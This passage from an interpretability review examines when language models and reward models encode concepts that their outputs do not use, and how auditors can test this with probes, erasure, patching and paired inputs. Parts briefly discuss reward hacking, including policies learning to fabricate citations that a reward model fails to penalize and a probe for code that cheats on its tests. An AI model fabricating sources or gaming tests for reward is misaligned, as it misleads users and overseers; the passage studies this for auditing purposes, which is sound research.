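| Reinforcement learning, strong anchor (β = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, long run with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
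| Reinforcement learning (β = 0.04), long run with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

Supervised fine-tuning gives the clearest case of information that a probe can still read but the model mostly stops using. The model learned to copy a demonstrator who always named the same symbol for each class, whatever the nuisance variable was. After this training, a probe could read the visible part at 0.98 of its former level, but the model's choices responded to the nuisance variable only 0.15 times as strongly as before.

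The anchor in the table is the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to the model it started as. With this penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the original model's probability for each answer a by exp(q(a)/β), where q(a) is the expected reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The ratio between two answers becomes

π(a) / π(a′) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(a′) ] · exp( (q(a) − q(a′)) / β )

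where π₀ is the original model. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the original ratio survives. So if the original model favored one symbol over another by 3 to 1 when the nuisance variable was 0, and by 1 to 3 when it was 1, the trained policy does the same. It keeps using information that the reward ignores.

Reinforcement learning with the strong anchor and supervised fine-tuning produced almost the same reward, 0.691 and 0.693, but use was 1.00 in one case and 0.15 in the other. We therefore can't tell from a policy's reward whether the policy still uses information that doesn't affect that reward.

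Removing the anchor had less consistent effects. The small transformers settled on one symbol per class regardless of history, so they used the history less. When Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3 language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the models' original preferences among equally rewarded answers became ten to twenty times stronger. With an anchor, both kinds of model returned to their original preferences. The evidence that an anchor preserves use of the history is therefore better than the evidence that use declines without one.

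The invisible part disappeared only when the researchers extended post-training from 5,000 steps to 50,000 and applied heavy weight decay. After supervised fine-tuning, its readability was 0.69 at 10,000 steps, 0.30 at 30,000 and 0.001 at 50,000, while the visible part was still at 0.90. These long runs used only one random seed each, but they suggest that training does not remove information just because it does not affect the reward.

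None of these models had a reward head, although some learned from preference pairs through direct preference optimization, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself. The closest equivalent was a design in which the models answered with new symbols. They had no earlier preferences about these symbols, much as a new reward head has no earlier preferences. These models never used the nuisance variable in their choices. Its visible part remained 94% to 99% as readable as before, while its share of the variance fell to between 0.1% and 7% of the original. If reward models behave similarly, the concepts they ignore should usually remain readable but account for very little of the variance in the hidden state.

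Probes could easily miss information that is encoded faintly, because many of them penalize large weights, and reading a faint signal requires large weights. Li and colleagues shrank part of a perfectly encoded belief state to 3% of its size. Ordinary least squares still explained 95% of the variation in the belief, but ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, explained only 14%. Anyone comparing a reward model with its base model should therefore rescale the hidden states before probing. They should also fit a new probe to each model, because in some of the anchored runs, post-training rotated the relevant directions by 20 to 77 degrees, and probes fitted to the original model failed although the information was intact.

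### Pythia, readable from step 1,000

A gap between encoding and use can also arise during pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* found one in Pythia-6.9B, where a probe could tell singular from plural earlier in training than the model could in its answers. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looked for the same gap in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks were simple contrasts between possible answers, some with distracting words or a misleading prior expectation.

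Linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onward, but the models' own answers took much longer to catch up. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the score for the right answer minus the score for its strongest rival separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.524 at step 1,000 and 0.909 at the end. The information was therefore readable at step 1,000, when the answers barely reflected it. This finding doesn't depend on any steering experiment.

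Xun then steered each model by adding a vector of length one along the probe direction, and compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the probe direction had no more effect than random directions. Of the other five effects, four were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive. By chance alone, about two of the 48 would fall outside the range Xun used.

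Xun concludes that the models increasingly encode the variable in the representation while their output uses it less and less. The steering test is doubtful evidence for this, because the push stayed the same size while the activations grew. Xun measured *headroom*, the typical size of the hidden state's component along the probe direction. In the largest model, it grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at step 143,000, so a push of length one went from about 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. The early pushes probably produced hidden states unlike any natural ones, which might explain why some of them backfired, and the late pushes may have been too weak.

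Comparing the push with random vectors of the same length solves part of this problem. If the output responds linearly, halving the length halves both effects, so the comparison doesn't change. But a network might respond only once a push is large enough to make one class look like the other. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tried. This would be reassuring if the strengths covered the natural range, but the paper does not list them.

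The comparison with headroom is weaker evidence. Xun divides the effect of a unit push by the headroom and finds that the ratio never exceeds 0.11% in the three largest models at the end of training. If the component grew 57-fold while the output's response to a unit push stayed the same, this ratio would fall to one fifty-seventh of its old value, even though the component's natural influence on the output would have grown 57-fold. Headroom also includes any constant offset along the direction, so it can grow without the two classes moving further apart.

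The late results also conflict with the models' behavior. By the end of training, the largest model's answers separated the classes well, so they must have depended on the variable or on something closely related to it. The push evidently didn't reproduce that dependence, probably in part because the direction came from logistic regression, which does not necessarily find the direction along which a concept varies. The effects were also hard to measure, since the largest anywhere was 0.016, about half the size of a typical random effect in the 12-billion-parameter model.

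A fairer test would scale the push with the activations. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, sets the size of each push by the highest natural activation of the feature being tested. It calls this a conventional heuristic and interprets only the direction and consistency of the effects. For Pythia, a natural size would be the gap between the two class means at each checkpoint. Xun could instead have patched in the hidden state from a matched prompt. Without such a test, *Lagged Coupling* is good evidence that information becomes readable before the answers reflect it, but weak evidence that fully trained models ignore it.

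### Inert directions can gain influence

If a network holds information that its output does not use, further training can bring that information into use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found an example by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. The reasoning version often stops partway through a solution ("Wait...") and tries another approach. The researchers ran the same reasoning texts through both models and computed a difference-of-means direction from hidden states shortly before these changes of approach.

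The direction from the original Llama made the reasoning model backtrack more often, about as effectively as a direction from the reasoning model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the original model backtrack. The simplest explanation is that the original model already represented something relevant, and reasoning training built the computation that turns it into backtracking. The direction may still have affected other behavior in the original model. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, and the direction was often active in that model without any backtracking.

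Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar change for truth. Across six language models and their post-trained versions, linear probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly. Several of the original models didn't use this information when asked, and post-training corrected their answers. Laubrock then copied hidden states between versions of four models. From the middle layers on, the improvement came from the token positions after the statement, where the model computes its answer. In earlier layers, the statement's own representation also contributed.

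Post-training can also make a model worse at using what it encodes. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On average, post-training made their answers less sensitive to the difference, although probes still separated the two kinds of text well. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about news articles to the training data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but began to rank chat messages backwards. A small amount of training data can therefore change whether a model uses information and in which direction.

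The fainter neglected information has become, the harder it is for a new output to learn to use it. Li and colleagues froze their trained models and fitted a new linear output to a task that needed the nuisance variable. The new output learned the task in 154 to 244 steps on the original model and in 233 to 432 steps after anchored reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, it had not learned the task within 2,000 steps, even though a probe could still recover most of the information. Retraining only the head of a reward model could therefore fail to make the model use a concept that a probe can read.

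Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger 2026 model, briefly describes such changes. To investigate why some kinds of misbehavior became more common during post-training, Anthropic's researchers steered the model along features from a sparse autoencoder. They found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training, which made it hard to attribute a change in behavior to a feature becoming more or less active. They also found no clear correlation between a feature's causal effect and how much its activity had shifted. The card gives no figures for either finding, so it doesn't show how often a feature with no effect gained one. But if effects change often, a direction that was inert at one checkpoint needs testing again after further training.

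## Policies that encode an answer they do not give

A policy gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Post-training can change how much this output depends on what the hidden state encodes. Because a policy has no single score, a researcher measuring this dependence has to specify whether to measure it for the next token, the final answer or the whole response.

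### From one score to many tokens

The output layer has a vector u for each token and gives the token a score of u · h. If a model must answer Yes or No, then, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), its answer depends only on the sign of

m = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

For this question, the policy works like a reward model with w = u_Yes − u_No. If the prompt offers options A and B instead, the relevant direction is u_A − u_B, so a concept perpendicular to the first direction may still determine the answer to the second prompt. An ordinary reward head, however, applies the same w to every prompt.

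Only a few directions have almost no effect on any token's score. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes a "dark space" made up of the 5% of directions to which the output layer responds least. The hidden state of a text's first token lies almost entirely in this space, which lets later tokens attend to it without distorting their predictions. Directions with a weak response can still be important, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports in its title.

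A concept that has no effect on the next token may still affect later ones, because later positions attend to earlier ones. This does not apply to the state after the last layer, which only the output layer reads. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that a network must also represent alternative continuations and intermediate steps that never directly affect the current token.

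For example, a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "apple" or "orange". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at that point to forecast the word after the article. In late layers, its top-five agreement with the model's own prediction reached about 90%, much higher than at random positions. Both words take "an", so information that separates them doesn't affect the article, but it determines the next word. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that such plans mostly concern the next few tokens.

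An experiment that erases a concept and measures only the next token could miss the concept's effect on later tokens. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, which counts a model as planning a later word only if some feature encodes that word and steering against the feature changes the tokens leading up to the word.

### Why a probe and an answer can disagree

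A policy may answer a question wrongly even though a probe on its hidden state gives the right answer. One interpretation is that the model has knowledge it does not express, which *Inside-Out* (2025) calls hidden knowledge. The paper found that, in three language models, scores computed from internal states measured 40% more factual knowledge on average than scores computed from outputs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on trials in which a model had picked the wrong value, and the probe recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

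The gap can also come from a badly placed threshold. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered Yes every time. A probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data had an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin m, which needs no probe. Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but m was so far above zero (4.6 standard deviations on average) that its sign never changed. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.9%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the margin, so the output contained almost all the information the probe detected.

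A researcher should therefore compare the probe with m before comparing it with the answer. Reward models don't have this problem when they compare two answers, because a constant added to both rewards cancels.

The probe may also solve the task itself. If a hidden state stores two numbers along two directions, a probe can add them even if the network never does. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using sums of three-digit numbers in Gemma 2 2B. The model got half of the sums wrong, but simple probes in late layers recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. At layer 5, probes read the digits of the numbers to be added with 88 to 100% accuracy but could not predict the sum well, so having the inputs was not enough for a probe to compute the answer. They conclude that the later probes probably refine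 partial, noisy information about the sum. The layer 5 test isn't conclusive, because that layer might store the digits in a form that is hard to add.

A confound in the data can also produce a gap. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming problem from its hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 problems. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. But the problems ranged from easy to hard, so the probe could do well by recognizing hard ones.

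*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) deals with this confound by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. This comparison isn't possible for Di Cicco's probe, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every attempt at a problem.

Some confounds are impossible to remove after the fact. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes on Qwen3-14B could distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive questions. The probes were 100% accurate, but their accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed the effects of source, number of options and response length. Each kind of question came from a different benchmark, so removing the effect of source also removes any real difference between the kinds. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the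 model represents the kind of reasoning. This is a good reason to distrust the 100% accuracy, but the drop to chance doesn't show that the representation is absent.

A probe also has an advantage over a prompted model because it learns from its training labels what the researcher means by each category. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), the task was to identify which capabilities a query requires, and the prompted model had seen only four examples. Only the probe got all three labels right on 29.6% of queries, and only the model did on 3.6%.

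### Causal questions that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report one of the largest gaps between a probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers. They tested nine chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions about cause and effect. In 80 of these questions, the prompt describes a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a linear probe on commonsense questions and applied it unchanged to these 80. The probe was right 96.9 to 100% of the time, while the models' Yes/No answers were right only 35.0 to 52.5% of the time. The gap was just as large in a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, so post-training is unlikely to be the cause.

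Ding and Zhang conclude that the hidden states encode the right causal direction but the models don't give it in their answers. However, they trained the probe on pairs of questions that swap cause and effect ("Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?"), and they acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the format of the question. The probe and the models also apparently had different tests, since the probe's accuracy of 99.4% corresponds to 159 correct decisions out of 160, but the models answered only 80 questions.

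The control task gave both questions in a pair the same random label. Probes learned these labels with 64 to 69% accuracy, so it is unlikely that the real probe simply memorized topics. But the questions in each pair differ in word order, so the control does not show whether the real probe relied on word order.

A better control used new questions that separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them. When Ding and Zhang left two of the six question types out of the probe's training data, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every question correctly. These results make a confound a more likely explanation of the original gap than unexpressed knowledge.

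The researchers also intervened on Qwen2.5-7B after its last layer. They found the main direction in which the hidden states of paired questions differ, then projected it out. This reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the two questions in a pair by 96.3%. Projecting out a sham direction, computed in the same way from questions about meaningless words, reduced the divergence by 31.7%, and projecting out a random direction had almost no effect.

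The erasure shows that the output depends on this direction, but not that the direction represents the right answer. The edit was also very large: the component along the direction averaged about 26 on commonsense questions, with a standard deviation of 3.8, so setting it to zero moved a typical state by about seven standard deviations. Ding and Zhang also tried a smaller edit, replacing the component on the unusual questions with its average from commonsense ones. This typically changed the component by about 2, and accuracy barely changed. They caution that 80 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

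Their patching experiment provides no evidence about what the original hidden state encoded. They took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the final hidden state with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. The model then got 57.1% right, compared with 31.0% when the replacement came from a random question. But after the last layer, only normalization and the output layer remain, so the patched model gives the answer to the other question. The patch succeeds whenever the right answers to both questions are the same word.

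The best evidence that Qwen2.5-7B had information it didn't express comes from changing the prompt. It was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% of the time when choosing between two arrows labeled A and B. The correct arrow was apparently always option A, so a preference for A could have raised the second score. The model didn't always choose A, since it scored below 40% when the same labels stood for "Yes" and "No", but a fair test would still alternate the order of the options.

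### The output layer as a third measurement

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) did alternate the order, which changed its main result. The study tested seven models on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. Mary is the one who leaves in "John told Mary to leave", while John is the one who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave", a pattern linguists call subject control. A model that always picks the nearest name gets only the first sentence right.

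For each sentence, the researchers measured the same choice between two names in three ways. They scored the model's own answers, applied the output layer directly to hidden states from each layer, and trained linear probes. The output layer is a useful comparison because it has no training labels to memorize. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns cover only subject control and give the probe's accuracy when the researchers held out a single sentence or every sentence with the same main verb, such as "promised".

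| Model | Answers | Output layer | Probe | Subject control, new sentence | Subject control, new verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 90.3 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 91.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 |
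| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.2 |

In every model, the probe did at least as well as the output layer, which did at least as well as the answers. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, because the output layer and probe columns report each model's best layer. With only 48 sentences, the best of a few dozen layers can easily score 60% by chance.

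The verb test is more revealing because the main verb determines who leaves, which lets a probe succeed by memorizing verbs. All eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb, *versprach* ("promised"). In the six smaller models, accuracy on new subject-control verbs fell to 50% or lower, while object-control sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" passed the same test. A probe would produce this pattern if it had memorized the few subject-control verbs and guessed the nearest name for every other verb. For these models, the probe scores are therefore weak evidence that the hidden state encodes who leaves.

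Qwen3-14B is the exception, and the clearest case of encoding. Its probe was still right 97.2% of the time on new verbs, so the hidden state probably does encode the relation. But when Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, the model's answers were right 91.7% or 93.8% of the time, depending on the format. Most of the gap between answers and probe had therefore come from a preference for one position. Some of the gap remained in a question format without listed options, where the model got 79.2% of subject-control sentences right.

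Lu and colleagues then used patching to find the layer where the output can use the information. They copied hidden states at the two names and the second verb ("leave") into sentences that a model had answered wrongly. To isolate the effect of correct information, they subtracted the success rate for states from other wrongly answered sentences. In the two base models they tested, patching helped most at or near the layer where the probe did best, by 21 and 24 percentage points. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, it helped most at layer 26, by 37 points, although the probe peaked at layer 16. In Qwen3-14B Instruct, patching helped most at layer 27 and the probe peaked at layer 17.

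They conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information later by about ten layers. The evidence for a shift of that size is weak. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probe stayed above 90% on new verbs from layer 12 to layer 25, so its peak is hard to locate. In the smaller model, the probe's peak may reflect memorized verbs. Patching the smaller model on object-control sentences lowered success by 35 points at layers 22 to 24 and raised it by 35 points at layer 26. Swings that large may be noise, since the model had answered only ten of those sentences wrongly before patching.

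Steering along the probe's direction, at up to five times the natural variation, corrected none of the smaller model's 18 wrong subject-control answers. However, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering multimodal models generally worked best at layers before the one where the probe was most accurate, though one model was an exception. A failed steering experiment at the probe's best layer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a concept.

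### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

Tiwari and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with a direction that does affect the output. When they instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely, their truth probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting out the probe's direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the model's True/False answers. They then asked which of 16,384 sparse autoencoder features were responsible.

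They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists, and only 22 of the top 200. Deleting the features on both lists flipped more answers than deleting those only on the probe's list. The next table compares the effects of deleting different sets of 16 features. The last column shows how much each deletion changed the probe's output.

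| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe on real inputs | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Deleting the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's output more than deleting the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. It also removed more of the hidden state's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%), so a smaller edit doesn't explain the difference. A feature can point in the same direction as the probe but rarely be active. Deleting features chosen by their contribution on real inputs flipped almost as many answers as projecting out the whole direction. The probe was therefore a reasonable guide to what the model used, as long as the researchers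 took each feature's activity into account.

The evidence that these features represent truth is weaker. Deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, but the deletion also flipped a larger share of its "True" answers (12.1%) than of its "False" ones (4.4%). Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the deletion did not restore the correct answers. The features may partly encode a tendency to say "True". A badly placed threshold may also explain part of the gap between the probe and the answers. Comparing the probe with the model's True/False margin would test this.

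This method works only if the autoencoder captures what the probe detects. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for code that cheats on its tests, the autoencoder preserved just 26% of the probe's signal. Deleting features then had little effect on the original probe, so the team did not interpret the result causally.

### Concepts that a method can read but barely steer

The best probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* separated true from false perfectly. The paper also tested steering. In one model trained with reinforcement learning, adding small amounts of the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 contexts where the model normally answered falsely. The amounts may have been too small, or the model may not use that direction.

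*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, mentioned earlier, found a smaller gap between reading and steering in Qwen3 14B. The researchers computed a direction for each category, such as "part of France". To read a word's category, they picked the direction that best matched its hidden state. To steer the model, they subtracted the direction for the word's real category, added the direction for another one, and checked whether the model now gave the new category a higher probability. They did this at every layer, so they didn't have to choose one.

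| Domain | Read correctly, Qwen3 14B | Steered successfully, Qwen3 14B | Steered successfully, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 55% | 63% |
| Research topics | 58% | 12% | 14% |
| Persons | 85% | 25% | 69% |
| Organizations | 90% | 46% | 75% |
| Organisms | 80% | 12% | 65% |

Controls make a trivial explanation of the reading results unlikely. When the researchers shuffled the category labels in the test data, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models they studied. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length almost never steered the answer, while the computed directions did so 56% of the time.

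The researchers kept only words whose categories the model had already identified correctly, so this isn't a case of a model encoding an answer it doesn't give. Qwen3 14B must have used some information about the categories to identify them. Its low steering scores suggest that the method found directions that predict the category but only weakly influence the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned in one domain often predicted categories in another but seldom steered them, so the model may not rely on a direction even if it generalizes well to new data.

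## What an auditor can conclude from a probe

An auditor of a reward model usually wants to know whether the score changes with some concept and, if so, whether it should. If an intervention shows that the score does not change with a concept the probe can detect, whether this is a fault depends on the concept.

It is good if the reward head ignores a concept such as length or flattery, which would otherwise bias the score. A reward model processes the whole answer, so its hidden states will almost certainly encode the answer's length, and this does no harm if the score doesn't depend on it. A high AUROC for length also doesn't show whether the model favors long or short answers. In the experiments by Fein and colleagues, probes detected length almost perfectly in the four newer models, which penalized long answers, and less well in DeBERTa, which rewarded them.

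The same result is a problem for a harm that the score should penalize, such as a fabricated citation. The policy may learn to fabricate citations, because an invented source earns the same reward as a real one and takes less work to produce.

Naboulsi (2026) provides some evidence that this happens in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve open language models at different stages of training and looked for citations that don't exist or don't support the claim. In models with post-training, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a bad one from 34% to 74%. In models without post-training, which seldom cite anything, the share fell from 9% to under 1%. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information about which were real. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86%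 of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, since the study did not vary the reward during training.

### Four possible outcomes

The table shows what an auditor can conclude, depending on whether the probe finds the concept and whether an intervention changes the score.

| Probe | Intervention | What an auditor may conclude | Errors that could produce the same result |
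|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the concept | Changes the score | The model encodes the concept, and the score depends on it for the answers tested | The probe and the edit both picked up a correlated feature; the edit created an unnatural hidden state |
| Finds the concept | No change | The model encodes the concept, but the score did not need it at that layer for those answers | The edit used the wrong direction; the model had a backup copy or repaired itself; effects cancelled on average |
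| Fails | Changes the score | The score depends on something the edit changed, possibly a form of the concept that the probe can't read | The edit changed something else too, or did general damage |
| Fails | No change | The score did not respond to this edit on these answers, and the encoding remains unknown | The probe was too simple, had too little data or read the wrong layer or token; the edit was too weak |

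When a probe fails, it gives no direction worth erasing, so the auditor has to change the text or patch whole hidden states instead. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, as in the earlier example of two coordinates that agree or disagree. Barez and colleagues say it is inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a model doesn't encode a property, or to judge a model's safety from probe results.

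"No change" also needs a definition, because a measured change is almost never exactly zero. The auditor should decide before the test what size of effect would be too small to matter, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything larger. A wide interval around zero doesn't show that the score ignores the concept.

### Why paired inputs come first

An audit should begin with pairs of answers that differ only in the concept. The difference between their scores directly measures how much the reward changes when the concept does. This measurement covers every route from the text to the score, so self-repair can't hide an effect as it can when a researcher edits one layer. The auditor then reuses the pairs to train the probe, compute the concept direction and run the patching experiments, so a flaw in the pairs would spoil all of these steps.

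Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity to measure as an average treatment effect:

ATE = E[ R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀) ]

Here y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same response with and without the concept, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. To make the pairs, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of each response and nothing else, but it also fixed typos. One film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. The rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, which made it look as if opening with a vowel lowered the score. They then had GPT-4o revise the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. That version also scored −5.6, so the gap had come from the typos.

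Comparing the two rewrites cancels side effects that GPT-4o introduces in both directions. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward independently of the concept. For several leading reward models, a plain comparison of long and short responses gave a much larger estimated effect of length than the double rewrite did.

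Citations would probably violate the assumption about direction. A language model replacing an invented paper with a real one will tend to choose a famous paper. No opposite change occurs when it replaces a real paper with an invented one, so rewriting twice wouldn't cancel the bias toward famous papers. It would be safer to take real papers from a database and match the invented ones to them on field, year and length.

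Someone also has to check the pairs. For *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, a human reviewer read 100 edits meant to remove one feature without changing the correct label. The edits removed the feature in 98 cases and preserved the label in 94. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model add or remove qualities that a Skywork reward model might respond to, and compares those edits with untargeted ones. An auditor could use untargeted edits to measure how much the score moves when nothing relevant changes.

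If two concepts usually occur together, the pairs should separate them. False claims may come with fabricated citations more often than true ones, so a reward model that penalizes false claims could appear to penalize fabrication. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) avoids this with a balanced design that presents both true and false claims with real and fabricated citations.

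An auditor cannot always get two texts that differ only in the concept. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and uses approximations written by language models. Matched pairs are harder to write when the concept affects more of the text. Adding a citation changes one line, but making an answer more helpful changes its content, its length and often its tone. Sycophancy depends on both the prompt and the answer, so an auditor might keep the answer and change the user's opinion in the prompt. But the new prompt could affect the score in other ways.

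Some concepts, such as whether the writer believed what they wrote, leave no trace in the text. A reward model gives identical texts identical hidden states and scores, so no pair of texts can isolate such a concept. A probe for the concept can only detect something in the text that tends to accompany it.

### From the pairs to the hidden states

If the pairs show a large score gap, the reward depends on the concept, and the remaining steps help locate the source of that dependence. If the gap is close to zero, the auditor needs a probe to find out whether the model fails to represent the concept or represents it without using it in the reward. These faults need different repairs, because a new head can't use information that the final hidden state lacks.

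The auditor should test the probe on pairs that share no names or phrases with the probe's training data. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that probes can depend heavily on telltale words, so the auditor should compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. The auditor should also compare it with a probe on the language model as it was before reward training.

The auditor next erases the concept in a middle layer, using LEACE or mean projection. The two controls, described earlier, are removing random directions and erasing something known to affect the score. Erasing the concept at the final layer would only remove the average gap already measured with the pairs.

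Patching at earlier layers can show where the model uses the concept. If two answers get the same score, copying every hidden state at one layer from one answer to the other won't change the score, because it reproduces the other answer's score. Copying only some positions or components is more informative, since it can reveal two effects that cancel.

An auditor needs to repeat all of this after further training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found cosines of at least 0.99 between concept directions in small language models before and after reinforcement learning. But some directions rotated considerably in the artificial worlds built by Li, Zheng and colleagues, so an auditor can't assume an old probe still fits. Even if the direction hasn't moved, the reward head's weight on it may have changed.

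### An invented audit of fabricated citations

This example and its numbers are invented. A company trains a research assistant against a 32-layer reward model, and an auditor wants to know whether the reward model penalizes fabricated citations. Rewards for different answers to the same question typically vary by about 2 points, so the auditor decides in advance that a penalty below 0.2 points is too small to matter.

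The auditor collects 2,000 answers, 200 from each of ten scientific fields, and each answer cites one real paper. The auditor then copies each answer and replaces the paper's title and authors with invented ones that have the same number of tokens. The auditor fits the probe on half the pairs and tests it on the other half.

On the 1,000 test pairs, the real citation scores only 0.02 points higher on average than the fabricated one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.06. Deleting the citation lowers the score by 1.1 points, so the model does reward citations. Adding a second fabricated citation raises it by 0.4 points.

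Medicine is an exception to these averages. The real citation scores 0.30 points higher in medicine, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.42, but 0.01 lower in the other nine fields. The auditor therefore reports medicine separately in the remaining tests.

| Measurement | Medicine | Other nine fields |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap, real minus fabricated | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Probe AUROC, final hidden state | 0.88 | 0.88 |
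| Score gap after erasing fabrication at layer 16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Score gap after erasing a random direction at layer 16 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Score rise from patching citation tokens at layer 4 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Score rise from patching citation tokens at layer 16 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Score rise from patching citation tokens at layer 28 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The probe works equally well in both groups, although no paper or author appears in both the training and test data. A classifier given only the text has an AUROC of 0.56, while a probe on the original language model has an AUROC of 0.87. So the information comes mostly from pretraining, and the fields differ in how the score depends on it.

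But the probe probably detects, in part, whether the network has seen a paper before, and it may not be detecting fabrication as such. Its AUROC falls to 0.74 when the real papers have fewer than 50 citations.

The auditor then applies LEACE at layer 16, from the citation onward. Probes trained after the erasure have an AUROC of 0.52 at that layer and 0.54 at the final layer, so later layers haven't rebuilt the information in a form that a linear probe can detect. The erasure removes most of the penalty in medicine and makes no real difference elsewhere. To check the method, the auditor also erases whether the answer has a citation at all, which cuts the reward for a citation from 1.1 points to 0.2.

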